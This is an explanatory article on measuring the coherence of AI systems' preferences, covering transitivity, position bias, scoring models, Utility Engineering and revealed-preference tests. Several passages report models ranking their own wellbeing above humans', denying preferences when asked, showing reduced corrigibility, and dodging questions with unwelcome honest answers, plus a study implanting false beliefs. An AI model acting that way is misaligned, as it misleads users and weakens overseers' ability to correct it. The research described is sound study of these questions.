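# Measuring the coherence of an AI system's actions and thoughts across contexts

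## What coherence means and what can be measured

The coherence of an AI system is the degree to which one set of preferences and beliefs can explain its choices, stated beliefs and stated aims together. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the train over the plane because low emissions matter more than speed, then an hour later recommends the plane over the train to the same traveller for the same trip. No single ranking of the two options fits both recommendations. Economists, psychologists and philosophers developed ways to detect such conflicts in people during the twentieth century. Researchers now apply these methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

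Measuring coherence can help predict what a system will do and reveal whether it pursues goals of its own, beyond what its users ask for. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a related one. If a system steers towards the same outcome in many unrelated situations without being prompted, that is some evidence that it has a goal of its own, though researchers disagree about how much danger coherence by itself would indicate.

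### Preferences, orderings and utility

Suppose an AI assistant can spend the next hour on one of three jobs: summarising a report (A), repairing a program (B) or translating a letter (C). A preference is a comparison between two of these, for instance A over B. In *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, Rubinstein (2012) describes preferences as the answers to a questionnaire with one question for each pair of options. The respondent may tick only "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I am indifferent". "It depends on the circumstances" is not allowed, and neither is "I love x and I hate y", because the questionnaire does not measure how strong a preference is.

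Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference. Answers that meet both conditions form an ordering, a ranking of all the options with no cycles. Rubinstein also requires the answer to stay the same whichever option the question names first.

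Without indifference, the three questions about A, B and C have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Six are orderings and two are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. A chooser that tossed a coin for each question would avoid a cycle three times in four, so a test with only three options has little power.

A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options. For the ordering A, B, C, the numbers 3, 2, 1 work. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives a method that works for every ordering of a finite set, which is to number each option by how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose the chooser prefers x to y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count includes every option that y's does. It also includes x itself, which y's does not, so x gets the higher number. By the same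 reasoning, two options get equal numbers if the chooser is indifferent between them.

The recipe fails for the cycle because each option is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three get the number 2, which contradicts the three strict preferences. No other numbers would work either, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which would make A's number larger than itself. For a finite set of options, then, preferences can be represented by a utility function if and only if they form an ordering.

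Only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Rubinstein points out that any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good utility function, so 900, 2, 1 describes the same assistant as 3, 2, 1. Giving meaning to the gaps between the numbers requires more data, usually choices between lotteries.

None of this requires the chooser to have a list of numbers, let alone consult one. An ordering shows only that the chooser behaves as if it were picking the best available option. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) likewise describes behaviour as if preference orderings had generated it, without implying anything about the mechanism. The same caveat applies to every measure of coherence discussed here. A good fit does not establish that a system wants anything in the way a person does, or whether it has experiences.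 Because some goal can be made to fit any behaviour, an "as if" description is useful only when it is simple enough to predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

### The money pump

The money pump is the best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a fault. Suppose the assistant prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit from its budget to swap a job for one it prefers. If it starts with A and is offered each swap in turn, it will trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. It then has the job it started with and 3 fewer units, and nothing in its preferences stops it from making the same trades again.

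Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a 1955 money pump in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate pays the dean $20 each time he swaps his contract for one he prefers. After three swaps, he has his first contract back and $60 less.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists two assumptions behind the argument: the options must combine with money (or some other good the chooser cares about), and at every step the chooser must be willing to give up some amount for the preferred option, however much it has already paid. A chooser that never pays for a swap can't be exploited this way, even if its preferences are cyclic. Another objection is that a chooser that knows the whole series of offers can see where it leads and turn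 one down. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard version of the argument, but he builds other series of offers that he argues would exploit even a chooser that looks ahead.

This dispute has limited bearing on measurement, because a cycle in the recorded preferences rules out any single ordering of the options, whether or not anyone could profit from it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper which found that intransitive preferences in language models can be exploited by money pumps.

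### Actions and thoughts

The simplest action a language model can take is to choose between two options by answering "A" or "B", and researchers use the letter as evidence. A tool call is a request to another program, such as to search a database or issue a refund, and it leaves a log entry with the tool's name and the details of the request. A completed task leaves a product that researchers can inspect, such as an altered file or a translated letter. Researchers can collect thousands of choices cheaply. Completed tasks take more time and money, but they show what the system does when it has to carry out the option it chose.

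"Thought" here means any of four things: a stated belief ("there is a 70% chance of rain"), a stated aim ("I am trying to keep the cost down"), written reasoning, or an internal representation. The first three are text in the model's output. Written reasoning is the working that many models produce before their final answer. An internal representation is a pattern in the numbers that the model computes while processing text. It does not appear in the transcript, so a researcher needs access to the model's internals to record it, and then a further test of what the pattern stands for.

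An AI agent's actions and its stated thoughts are less distinct than a person's. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, describes the loop in which an agent works. The model produces text, a surrounding program parses that text into an action, a tool or website returns a result, and the result goes into what the model reads next. A refund and a remark about refunds are both strings of text until the program acts on one of them. A stated aim is therefore one more output, which may or may not agree with the others, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a report of the process that produced them. Andrews cites a study by Yamin and colleagues in which the probabilities that models stated did not fully explain their decisions.

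### What coherence does not imply

A model can be coherent and still be wrong. For example, it might rank cities by population with Chicago above Los Angeles, Los Angeles above New York, and Chicago above New York. These rankings are consistent with each other, but the order is backwards. Estimates can also be close to the truth without being coherent. If it rains on 65 days in 100, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain is within five points on both figures. But the figures add up to 110%, so someone betting against both in the right proportions would profit whatever the weather.

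Coherence is also separate from having good values. Andrews stresses that a system can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still follow a terrible utility function; one that always favoured the outcome with the most deaths would pass any test for cycles. Conversely, a system that favours malaria nets over school meals, school meals over clean water, and clean water over malaria nets has cyclic preferences, though few people would object to any one of those choices. Ajayi and colleagues hold that trust requires values that are reasonable and fit together.

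Coherence is also different from capability. A three-line program that always picks the alphabetically first option ranks its options with perfect consistency but can do nothing else. Rubinstein asked students to compare nine travel packages in all 36 possible pairs. Of the 458 who responded, 57 (12%) gave no intransitive answers, and the median number of intransitive triples was 7. Many of the violations involved two packages that were identical except for the order in which the description listed price, hotel and food. Since people who can follow a course in economic theory also give intransitive answers, it would be odd to treat a few cycles in a language model's choices as proof that it has no preferences.

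A system can give the same answer every time and still be incoherent. For example, it might choose A over B, B over C and C over A in every one of 100 trials. Another system might have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. If it always picks the first option, it is predictable, but its preference between A and B reverses whenever the experimenter swaps their order. Conversely, a system that picks A over B in only 80 of 100 trials may have a coherent ordering with some randomness in its choices.

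### Why the same question can get different answers

That randomness is partly there by design. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and (in the usual setting) draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, a number T that the operator sets, controls how far the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. If only two answers are possible, with scores a and b, the probability of answering A is

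P(A) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)).

If a model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it picks A with a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1. That probability rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100%. Two runs at the same temperature can yield different answers without any change in the model, because both are draws from the same probabilities. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs can't distinguish a preference of 51 to 49 from one of 99 to 1, since the model picks the preferred option every time.

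Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. Part of the reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces changes in that order to the way servers group requests from different users, and finds that reusing stored computations from earlier text can also alter the output. These tiny differences can grow. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning a model goes on to write. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that includes close calls between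 two options.

Noise here means variation in a system's answers when it is asked the same question again under the same conditions. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent that reads a live webpage or draws on a stored memory may receive a different input on each run, even if the user types the same request. If the input has changed, differences in the answers are not noise by this definition.

### Context and unfamiliar inputs

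Context is whatever surrounds a choice but should not change the preference, such as the wording, the order of the options, the language, the role the prompt assigns, and the earlier conversation. A coherent system's preferences stay the same when the context changes, apart from noise.

The experimenter has to judge which changes in context should not affect a system's choices, and this is difficult. The *Preferences* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, so her preference between the apple and nothing seems to reverse only if the description of her options leaves out that difference.

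Assigned roles raise a similar problem for AI systems. Andrews recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, because it is not clear that a model told to act as a weather forecaster should agree with the same model told to act as somebody else. But he does count it as a violation when a model gives conflicting answers to two paraphrases of the same problem.

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent or very rare in the system's training data. Examples might include an invented currency or a choice between two jobs that no one has written about. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so they usually have to build inputs that they have good reason to think are new. Familiar options are a weak test of whether a model's ordering of options extends to new ones, because the training text may have ranked them many times and the model may just reproduce that ranking.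 Ajayi and colleagues call coherent values "probably a necessary precondition" for agents that people can trust to act safely outside the situations they were trained on.

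## Choosing the options and collecting the choices

To test a system for coherence, an experimenter draws up a list of options and asks the system to choose between pairs of them. A poor design can make a system with no preferences look orderly, or one with clear preferences look random.

### Options and wording

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). Combining 17 returns with 10 standard deviations gave 170 portfolios. Anyone who likes return and dislikes risk should pick a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative, so the experimenters could use such pairs to check for plain mistakes. All twelve models passed this check. However, an orderly ranking of portfolios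 by two numbers may be weak evidence about other kinds of choices.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, used more lifelike options, including questions from Quora and assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. Such options differ in many ways at once, so a model that avoids real-estate assignments might really be avoiding spreadsheets. The researchers acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the preferences they found.

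The wording of the question also matters. Buchanan and Foster told models to choose the portfolio they preferred and "reply with A or B only". They then repeated the test on open-weight models with a compact table and with more neutral verbs. For each set of three portfolios in which two choices implied a third, they checked whether the model's third choice matched the implied one. With the original wording, Qwen3 8B's third choice matched in 96% of cases, compared with 94% with the table and 90% with the neutral verbs. The larger Qwen3 14B scored 98%, 97% and 100%. A difference of a few percentage points between two models may therefore come from the prompt.

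### Forced choice and refusals

A forced choice requires the system to pick one of two options. This produces an answer for every pair, which makes cycles easy to count, but it imposes completeness instead of testing for it. An indifferent system still has to answer, so its choice may depend on chance or on the options' positions. Allowing the system to answer "no preference" or "neither" solves that problem, but it also lets the system skip the comparisons it finds hardest.

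Some models fail to pick an option even when told to. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B put only 76% of its probability on the permitted letters, and that 96% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's answers were valid. Some of the remainder comes from models starting an answer with a formatting mark, such as an asterisk, rather than from refusals.

Dropping refusals can make a system look more coherent than it is. Suppose a system ranks five options A, B, C, D, E in that order, except that it picks D over A. Two of the ten possible triples are then cycles (A over B, B over D, D over A; and A over C, C over D, D over A), so the cycle rate is 20%. If the system instead refuses to compare A with D, and the researcher drops that pair, the three triples that contain it disappear. None of the other seven is a cycle, so the measured rate falls to zero. Random refusals would mostly just shrink the sample,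 but systems may well refuse most often where their preferences conflict, and those comparisons are the most likely to produce cycles.

The way researchers treat non-answers can change a result a great deal. A measurement of beliefs in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The researchers compared two ways of training false beliefs into a model. One trains the finished model directly. The other trains a checkpoint, a saved copy from an earlier stage of training, and adds the resulting change to the finished model. To look for side effects, they asked both versions whether invented people, companies and objects were real, and had another model grade the replies as "real", "fictional" or "unknown".

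For Llama 3.3 70B, only 32% of the directly trained version's replies received a definite grade, compared with 71% for the other version. Excluding "unknown" replies, the directly trained version's belief in the invented things was 60 percentage points higher than the other version's. The gap was 44 points if "unknown" counted as a denial and 25 if it counted as half a belief.

A safer practice is to report the refusal rate for each pair and calculate the cycle rate twice, once with the missing answers filled in to produce the fewest cycles and once to produce the most. In the example with five options, this would give a range of 0 to 2 cycles in ten triples.

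### Position bias

A system that always picks the option it reads first can look transitive, cyclic or indifferent, depending on how the experimenter orders the options. If the experimenter shows A before B, B before C and A before C, the system picks A, B and A, which looks like a transitive preference but only reflects the order of presentation. If the experimenter randomizes the order within each pair and shows each pair once, either option is equally likely to win, and the three choices form a cycle one time in four. If each pair appears in both orders, each option wins once against every other, and the system looks indifferent.

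Real models can come close to this. Wang and colleagues measured position bias on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On the work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option, which means odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. The direction of the bias can also change with the set of options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of 284 points towards the second option on the Quora-style questions and 196 points towards the first on the work assignments, so a correction estimated on one set of options may be wrong for another. Bias was smaller in models that could reason before answering. They averaged about 100 points on the work assignments, compared with more than 400 for the others.

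Offering the same option twice is a simple way to check for position bias. When Buchanan and Foster put one portfolio under both letters, Gemma 4 31B chose the same position almost every time. Yet after a correction for position, its choices between different portfolios were transitive in 97% of the testable triples. The bias mattered most when the model had no other reason to choose. Buchanan and Foster consider it harmless between identical portfolios, since the outcome is the same either way. But it can also affect a choice between two options that are nearly equal.

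The most direct remedy is to show every pair in both orders. Buchanan and Foster combine the two results with the formula

d = ½ (g₁ − g₂).

Here g₁ is the log-odds of answering A when option X has the letter A and option Y has the letter B, and g₂ is the log-odds of answering A after X and Y swap places. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of A to the probability of B.

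Suppose the model's preference for X is worth 1 and the first position is worth 2. Then g₁ = 2 + 1 = 3 and g₂ = 2 − 1 = 1, so d = 1. The model picks the first option 95% of the time when X is first and 73% of the time when Y is first, but the formula recovers a preference for X of 73%. Averaging the rates at which X wins in the two orders, 95% and 27%, would give only 61%. The researcher would learn even less from a single answer in each order, because the most likely result is one win for each option. The formula assumes that the first position is worth the same in both orders.

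Random order without repetition is weaker. It stops position bias from favouring any option on average, but turns the bias into noise that can create cycles. If the first option is always labelled A, researchers also can't tell a bias towards the first position from a bias towards the letter. Choosing the labels at random can separate the two. Buchanan and Foster tried this and found no meaningful difference.

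Another remedy is to estimate the bias along with the preferences. Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option one score, and added a term α for position:

odds of picking the first option = 10^((score of first − score of second + α)/400).

This separates the scores from the bias as long as α is the same for every pair. Wang and colleagues suspect that longer task descriptions increase position bias. If so, a single α would correct too much for some pairs and too little for others.

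### How many pairs, and which ones

A list of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 options make 124,750 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of questions to 249,500, and asking each one ten times brings the total to almost 2.5 million.

One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to choose a subset of pairs in advance. Wang and colleagues had 200 questions in ten categories, which gives 19,900 possible pairs. They numbered the questions in each category from 1 to 20 and compared only questions with the same number, which left 900 pairs. That is enough to compare categories, but it splits the questions into 20 separate groups of ten. Researchers can look for cycles only within a group, so they can check just 2,400 of the 1.3 million possible triples.

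Adaptive selection means choosing the next questions based on the answers so far. Nutter and colleagues used it to test whether their training had damaged the model's preferences over 500 items. They collected 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of all pairs, over five rounds, with five partners per item in each round. They then fitted a Thurstone model, which, like Bradley-Terry, gives each item one underlying score.

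Researchers usually adapt the questions because close contests provide more information. If a model picks one option with probability p, its answer provides information about the gap between the scores in proportion to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so an answer to the even contest provides about 25 times as much information. Buchanan and Foster describe a design with a broad first wave of questions and a second wave concentrated near the point of indifference. They did not use it in their main experiment because they wanted every model to face the same choices.

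A procedure that mostly tests pairs of options with similar scores can miss surprising choices between distant ones. Suppose a model ranks one option 10th and another 490th, but would choose the lower-ranked one if offered both. The procedure is unlikely to test that pair, and the fitted scores predict a strong preference for the higher-ranked one. The measure of decisiveness in Nutter and colleagues averages the fitted probabilities over all 124,750 pairs, but the model was never shown roughly nine in ten of them. Their cycle test used 1,000 triples of neighbours in the fitted ranking, so it would not catch such a reversal either. Neighbours also produce more cycles than distant options do, because the choices between them are close, so a cycle rate from neighbours isn't comparable with one from random triples.

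An easy safeguard is to choose some of the pairs for comparison at random. If 1% of all pairs contradicted the fitted ranking, 1,250 random pairs would include about 12 contradictions, and the experimenter could repeat those comparisons to find out whether the contradictions were noise.

### Repeats, token probabilities and earlier answers

A single answer cannot show whether a model picks an option 55% or 95% of the time. If a model picks A 60% of the time, ten independent answers give an estimate with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a hundred answers reduce it to 5. When the number of questions is fixed, each repeat replaces a question about another pair. New pairs are often more useful for estimating a ranking, since the fitted model combines evidence across pairs. Repeats are more useful for finding cycles, because a single stray answer can create or remove a cycle.

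If the model's provider allows it, researchers can read the token probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the model is about to answer, so they don't need to repeat the question. But the model then has to answer immediately, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. It might choose differently if it reasoned first. Sampling answers allows the model to reason and works with any model, but takes more computation.

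Token probabilities can also mislead if the model was about to write something else. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 3% and "B" 1%, with the other 96% on words that begin a longer reply. Scaling the two letters to add up to 100% turns this into a 75% preference for A. In their belief questions, Nutter and colleagues found that the two expected answers often had less than 5% of the probability between them. When they sampled full replies instead, the averages for the different models and types of entity kept nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.97), but the levels shifted. For example, the directly trained Llama model's belief in well-known fictional characters and things was 45% by token probabilities and 18% by sampled replies. It would be risky to assume that token probabilities are more reliable for choices than for beliefs.

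The experimenter must also decide whether to ask each question in a fresh conversation. Buchanan and Foster did so to keep one answer from influencing the next. In a continued conversation, a model that has already picked A over B and B over C can read those answers and infer that it ought to pick A over C. The transcript would then be coherent even if the model had no stable preference beforehand. A continued conversation is a fair test of an assistant that will be used in long sessions, but its answers are not independent, and an arbitrary early choice may affect all the later ones.

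### Making the model carry out its choice

In all these designs, a model only has to name an option. Buchanan and Foster call such answers revealed preferences, as economists do when they infer preferences from choices. Here they count as stated preferences, because the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is the option a system picks when it must then carry that option out.

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers in this second way. In each of three experiments, the model wrote its choice on the first line and then started the task.

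The first experiment gave models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones with the same length of output, so a dislike of long answers can't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models, though this trend was clear only among those that always reason before answering (r = 0.83, compared with r = 0.58 and p = 0.10 among the others).

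In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora and had a model write 20 more that would prompt the sort of essay models produce when told to write about anything they like. Nearly every model liked the model-written questions best, and requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored poorly with all 20 models. The researchers call this preference "leisure"-seeking, but the style of the model-written questions may have contributed to their appeal. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

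The third experiment used 180 GDPval assignments from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens without telling the model.

More capable models had fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate was −0.67, in line with what Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 for stated preferences. But Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, which include position bias. When they removed the models with a bias of 200 points or more (odds of about 3 to 1 for one position), the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02, 14 models). On the work assignments, the correlation ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across six alternative measures of capability with all the models included, but was only −0.25 (p = 0.42,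 13 models) after the removal.

The authors nevertheless regard the unfiltered results as more representative, because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave when options arrive in an arbitrary order. The unfiltered results are less convincing as evidence that more capable models have better-ordered preferences between tasks, because a fall in position bias alone could produce the same trend. The filtered result for work assignments is also inconclusive, because with 13 models a standard 95% interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to +0.35, which is compatible with a strong trend or with none. Preference strength, which the authors calculated after removing position bias, did rise with capability in both sets, but strong preferences can still form cycles.

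### Whether a task gives a model a stake

Economists call a choice procedure incentive-compatible if participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. A common method is to pay people according to one of their choices, selected at random. Someone who chooses the worse of two gambles may end up playing it, so a careless answer can cost money.

Wang and colleagues argue that their design follows the same logic because the model has to do the task it picks, such as sorting. They add that this holds even if the model recognises the situation as a test, and that most of the choices have no obvious "right" answer for such a model to aim at.

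Requiring a model to do the task it chooses is only partly like paying a person in an experiment. Economists can rely on people already wanting money, which gives them a reason to answer carefully about other things. The required task gives a model a similar reason only if it already prefers some tasks to others, which is what the experiment is meant to establish. A model with no preferences would lose nothing by picking the first option every time. The requirement to do the work did not prevent a bias of 257 to 1 in Llama 3.3 70B.

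The model writes the letter of its chosen option before it does any of the work, so when it chooses, the only difference from a stated preference is a sentence in the prompt telling it to carry on with the task. People can expect to be paid because they have been paid before, but a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier trials in which it had to do the task it picked. Its training may still have taught it to expect that such instructions lead to work.

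Having the model carry out the task is still useful because a researcher can check from the output whether it did the task it chose, switched to the other one or stopped partway. A letter alone would not show this. An experiment could test whether the instruction to do the work also changes the choice, by offering the same pairs to the same models, in both orders, with and without the instruction. If the choices did not differ, the instruction would have no detectable effect as an incentive, and a researcher who wanted only the choices could collect them with less computation by leaving it out.

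## Testing whether the choices fit one ordering

### Counting cycles

The simplest test is to count how many sets of three options contain a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Coin tosses produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, so that is the baseline for any measured rate. A rate of 20% is barely better than chance, while 1% is a twenty-fifth of the baseline.

Researchers can count the cycles from each option's number of wins, without inspecting every triple, but only if the system has compared every pair. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. An option that wins w of its comparisons beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so summing this over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle. For example, the earlier system ranks A, B, C, D, E in that order but picks D over A. Its options win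 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8 triples without a cycle. The other two of the ten triples are cycles.

The baseline depends on what researchers count. Buchanan and Foster score only the triples in which two choices imply a third. They found that Qwen3 8B made the implied choice 96% of the time, so its failure rate was 4%, compared with 50% for random choices.

A cycle rate measures how often choices conflict, although some conflicts may be noise. It does not provide a ranking that predicts the system's future choices.

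### Giving every option a score

The Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, does provide such a ranking. It assumes that each option has a score that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the chooser picks whichever option has the higher score at that moment. If the scores vary independently, then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

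Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%.

Suppose an assistant picks summarising a report (A) over repairing a program (B) in 84% of trials, and B over translating a letter (C) in 69%. Only the gaps between the means matter, so the experimenter can set C's mean to 0. If every variance is ½, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1, and the two rates give B a mean of 0.5 and A a mean of 1.5. The model then predicts that the assistant will pick A over C in Φ(1.5) = 93% of trials. The experimenter can check this prediction against the assistant's actual choices between A and C, a held-out pair that was not used in the fitting.

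If the assistant picks C over A in most trials, its choices form a cycle and the prediction fails. No set of scores can fit this cycle, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances.

The variances do affect how often the better option wins. If C had a variance of 3.5 instead of ½, the same means would predict 60% for B over C and 77% for A over C. This flexibility is a problem with only three options, because the model has four numbers to adjust (three means and three variances, minus an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit) but only three choice rates to fit. A researcher therefore has to fix the variances in advance, as in the example, or use many more options, since the number of pairs grows faster than the number of means and variances.

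With many options, researchers usually report held-out accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the system more often picks the option with the higher mean. Random choices give about 50%. This measure checks which option is picked more often, but not how much more often. If the model predicted that the assistant would pick A over C in 93% of trials, and the assistant picked A in only 55%, the pair would still count as a success.

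### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent use of this method on language models. It tested 18 open and five proprietary models, none newer than 2024. The 500 options were short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. In the prompt, models had to choose which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

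Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers for each pair, ten with the options in each order. An adaptive procedure chose 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, which the team used to fit 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each option. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs chosen at random, so the test could detect surprising choices between options with very different scores.

They also measured decisiveness, the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair, averaged over all pairs. The table compares GPT-4o with a simulated chooser that answered at random.

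| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Random answers score above 50% on decisiveness because 20 of them seldom split evenly. The paper treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an indifferent chooser also has complete preferences under the standard definition. Held-out accuracy is stronger evidence for an ordering. GPT-4o's fitted scores mispredicted its choice in about one in twelve held-out pairs.

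For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in a random triple was below 1%. The paper also gives the logarithm of this probability for GPT-4o (−1.61) and for random answers (−0.484), but it doesn't state the base, so readers can't convert either figure to a rate and compare it with 25%.

The fitted scores predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. The correlation between this accuracy and results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was 0.76. The fitted scores of more capable models were also more alike, which the paper attributes to overlapping training data. The paper concludes that value systems emerge as models grow.

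As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a decline in position bias might explain part of the trend, because a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent in every pair, leaving nothing for the scores to predict. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use position to express indifference. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first, but it chose the same option in both orders when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders also improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models. But these results don't show that the models are expressing indifference, because a constant bias towards one letter would produce the same results. Such a bias would decide only the close comparisons, and averaging would remove it.

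The team also used linear probes to look for the scores inside three Llama models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, with the weights trained to predict some quantity, here each option's mean and variance. Probes on the 1-billion-parameter model predicted choices little better than chance, while those on the 70-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of the fitted scores. The larger model's internal state therefore contains information about the ranking. The model may not use that information to choose, however, since a probe might succeed by picking up how pleasant a description sounds. A researcher could test this by altering the pattern the probe detects and checking whether the choices change.

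### Trade-offs between lives

The study is best known for the trade-offs it inferred between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues used options that stated a number N of some good X, such as lives in a given country, and fitted a curve to the scores:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another. If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) units of Y. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues also found a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. They note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

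These ratios can exaggerate small differences. With a slope of 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between the two curves, but with a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. A model that barely distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 100 can therefore appear to value one nationality ten times as much as another because its scores differ slightly.

The options also don't specify the current state of the world, so a model that believed cancer had already been cured might place little value on news of a cure. The authors acknowledge this but say they found little distortion from it in practice.

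In another test, the team added options in which the model's preferences would later reverse. In more capable models, reversing the strongest preferences lowered an option's score more. The team calls this a decline in corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to one's values, but cautions that the result does not show that current models resist such changes.

A more basic objection is that a model's answers to abstract comparisons may not match what it advises or does. A model whose one-letter answers favour lives in Japan might recommend an equal split if a health ministry asked it how to distribute vaccines. The exchange rate inferred from those answers would then be a poor guide to its behaviour as an assistant.

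In one of the study's experiments, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This shows that the scores extend beyond one-letter answers, but the choices are still hypothetical. Experiments in which the model has to do the task it picks, like those of Wang and colleagues, come closer to testing action.

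### Spending a budget

Economists have another test, in which the chooser divides a budget between goods at different prices. If a system buys bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, economists call X "directly revealed preferred" to Y, even if the purchase is hypothetical. If a chain of such comparisons leads from X to Y, they call X "revealed preferred" to Y.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, then X must cost at least as much as Y at the prices at which the system bought Y. Otherwise, when it bought Y, the system could instead have bought X, which its other choices rank at least as high, and had money left over. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximise some utility function that is continuous, increases with the quantity of each good, and is concave (roughly,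 extra units never become more valuable as the quantity grows).

Suppose a system has an income of 10 and there are two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys (2, 4), meaning 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices (2, 1) it buys (4, 2). It spends all of its income both times:

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

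The first purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), because the system could have bought (4, 2) for 8. GARP then requires (2, 4) to cost at least 10 at the second set of prices, but it costs only 8, so the axiom fails. The system has bought more of whichever good was more expensive. A trader could exploit this by buying (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and selling it to the system for 10 at the second, then buying (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and selling it to the system for 10 at the first, for a total profit of 4 on sales of 20.

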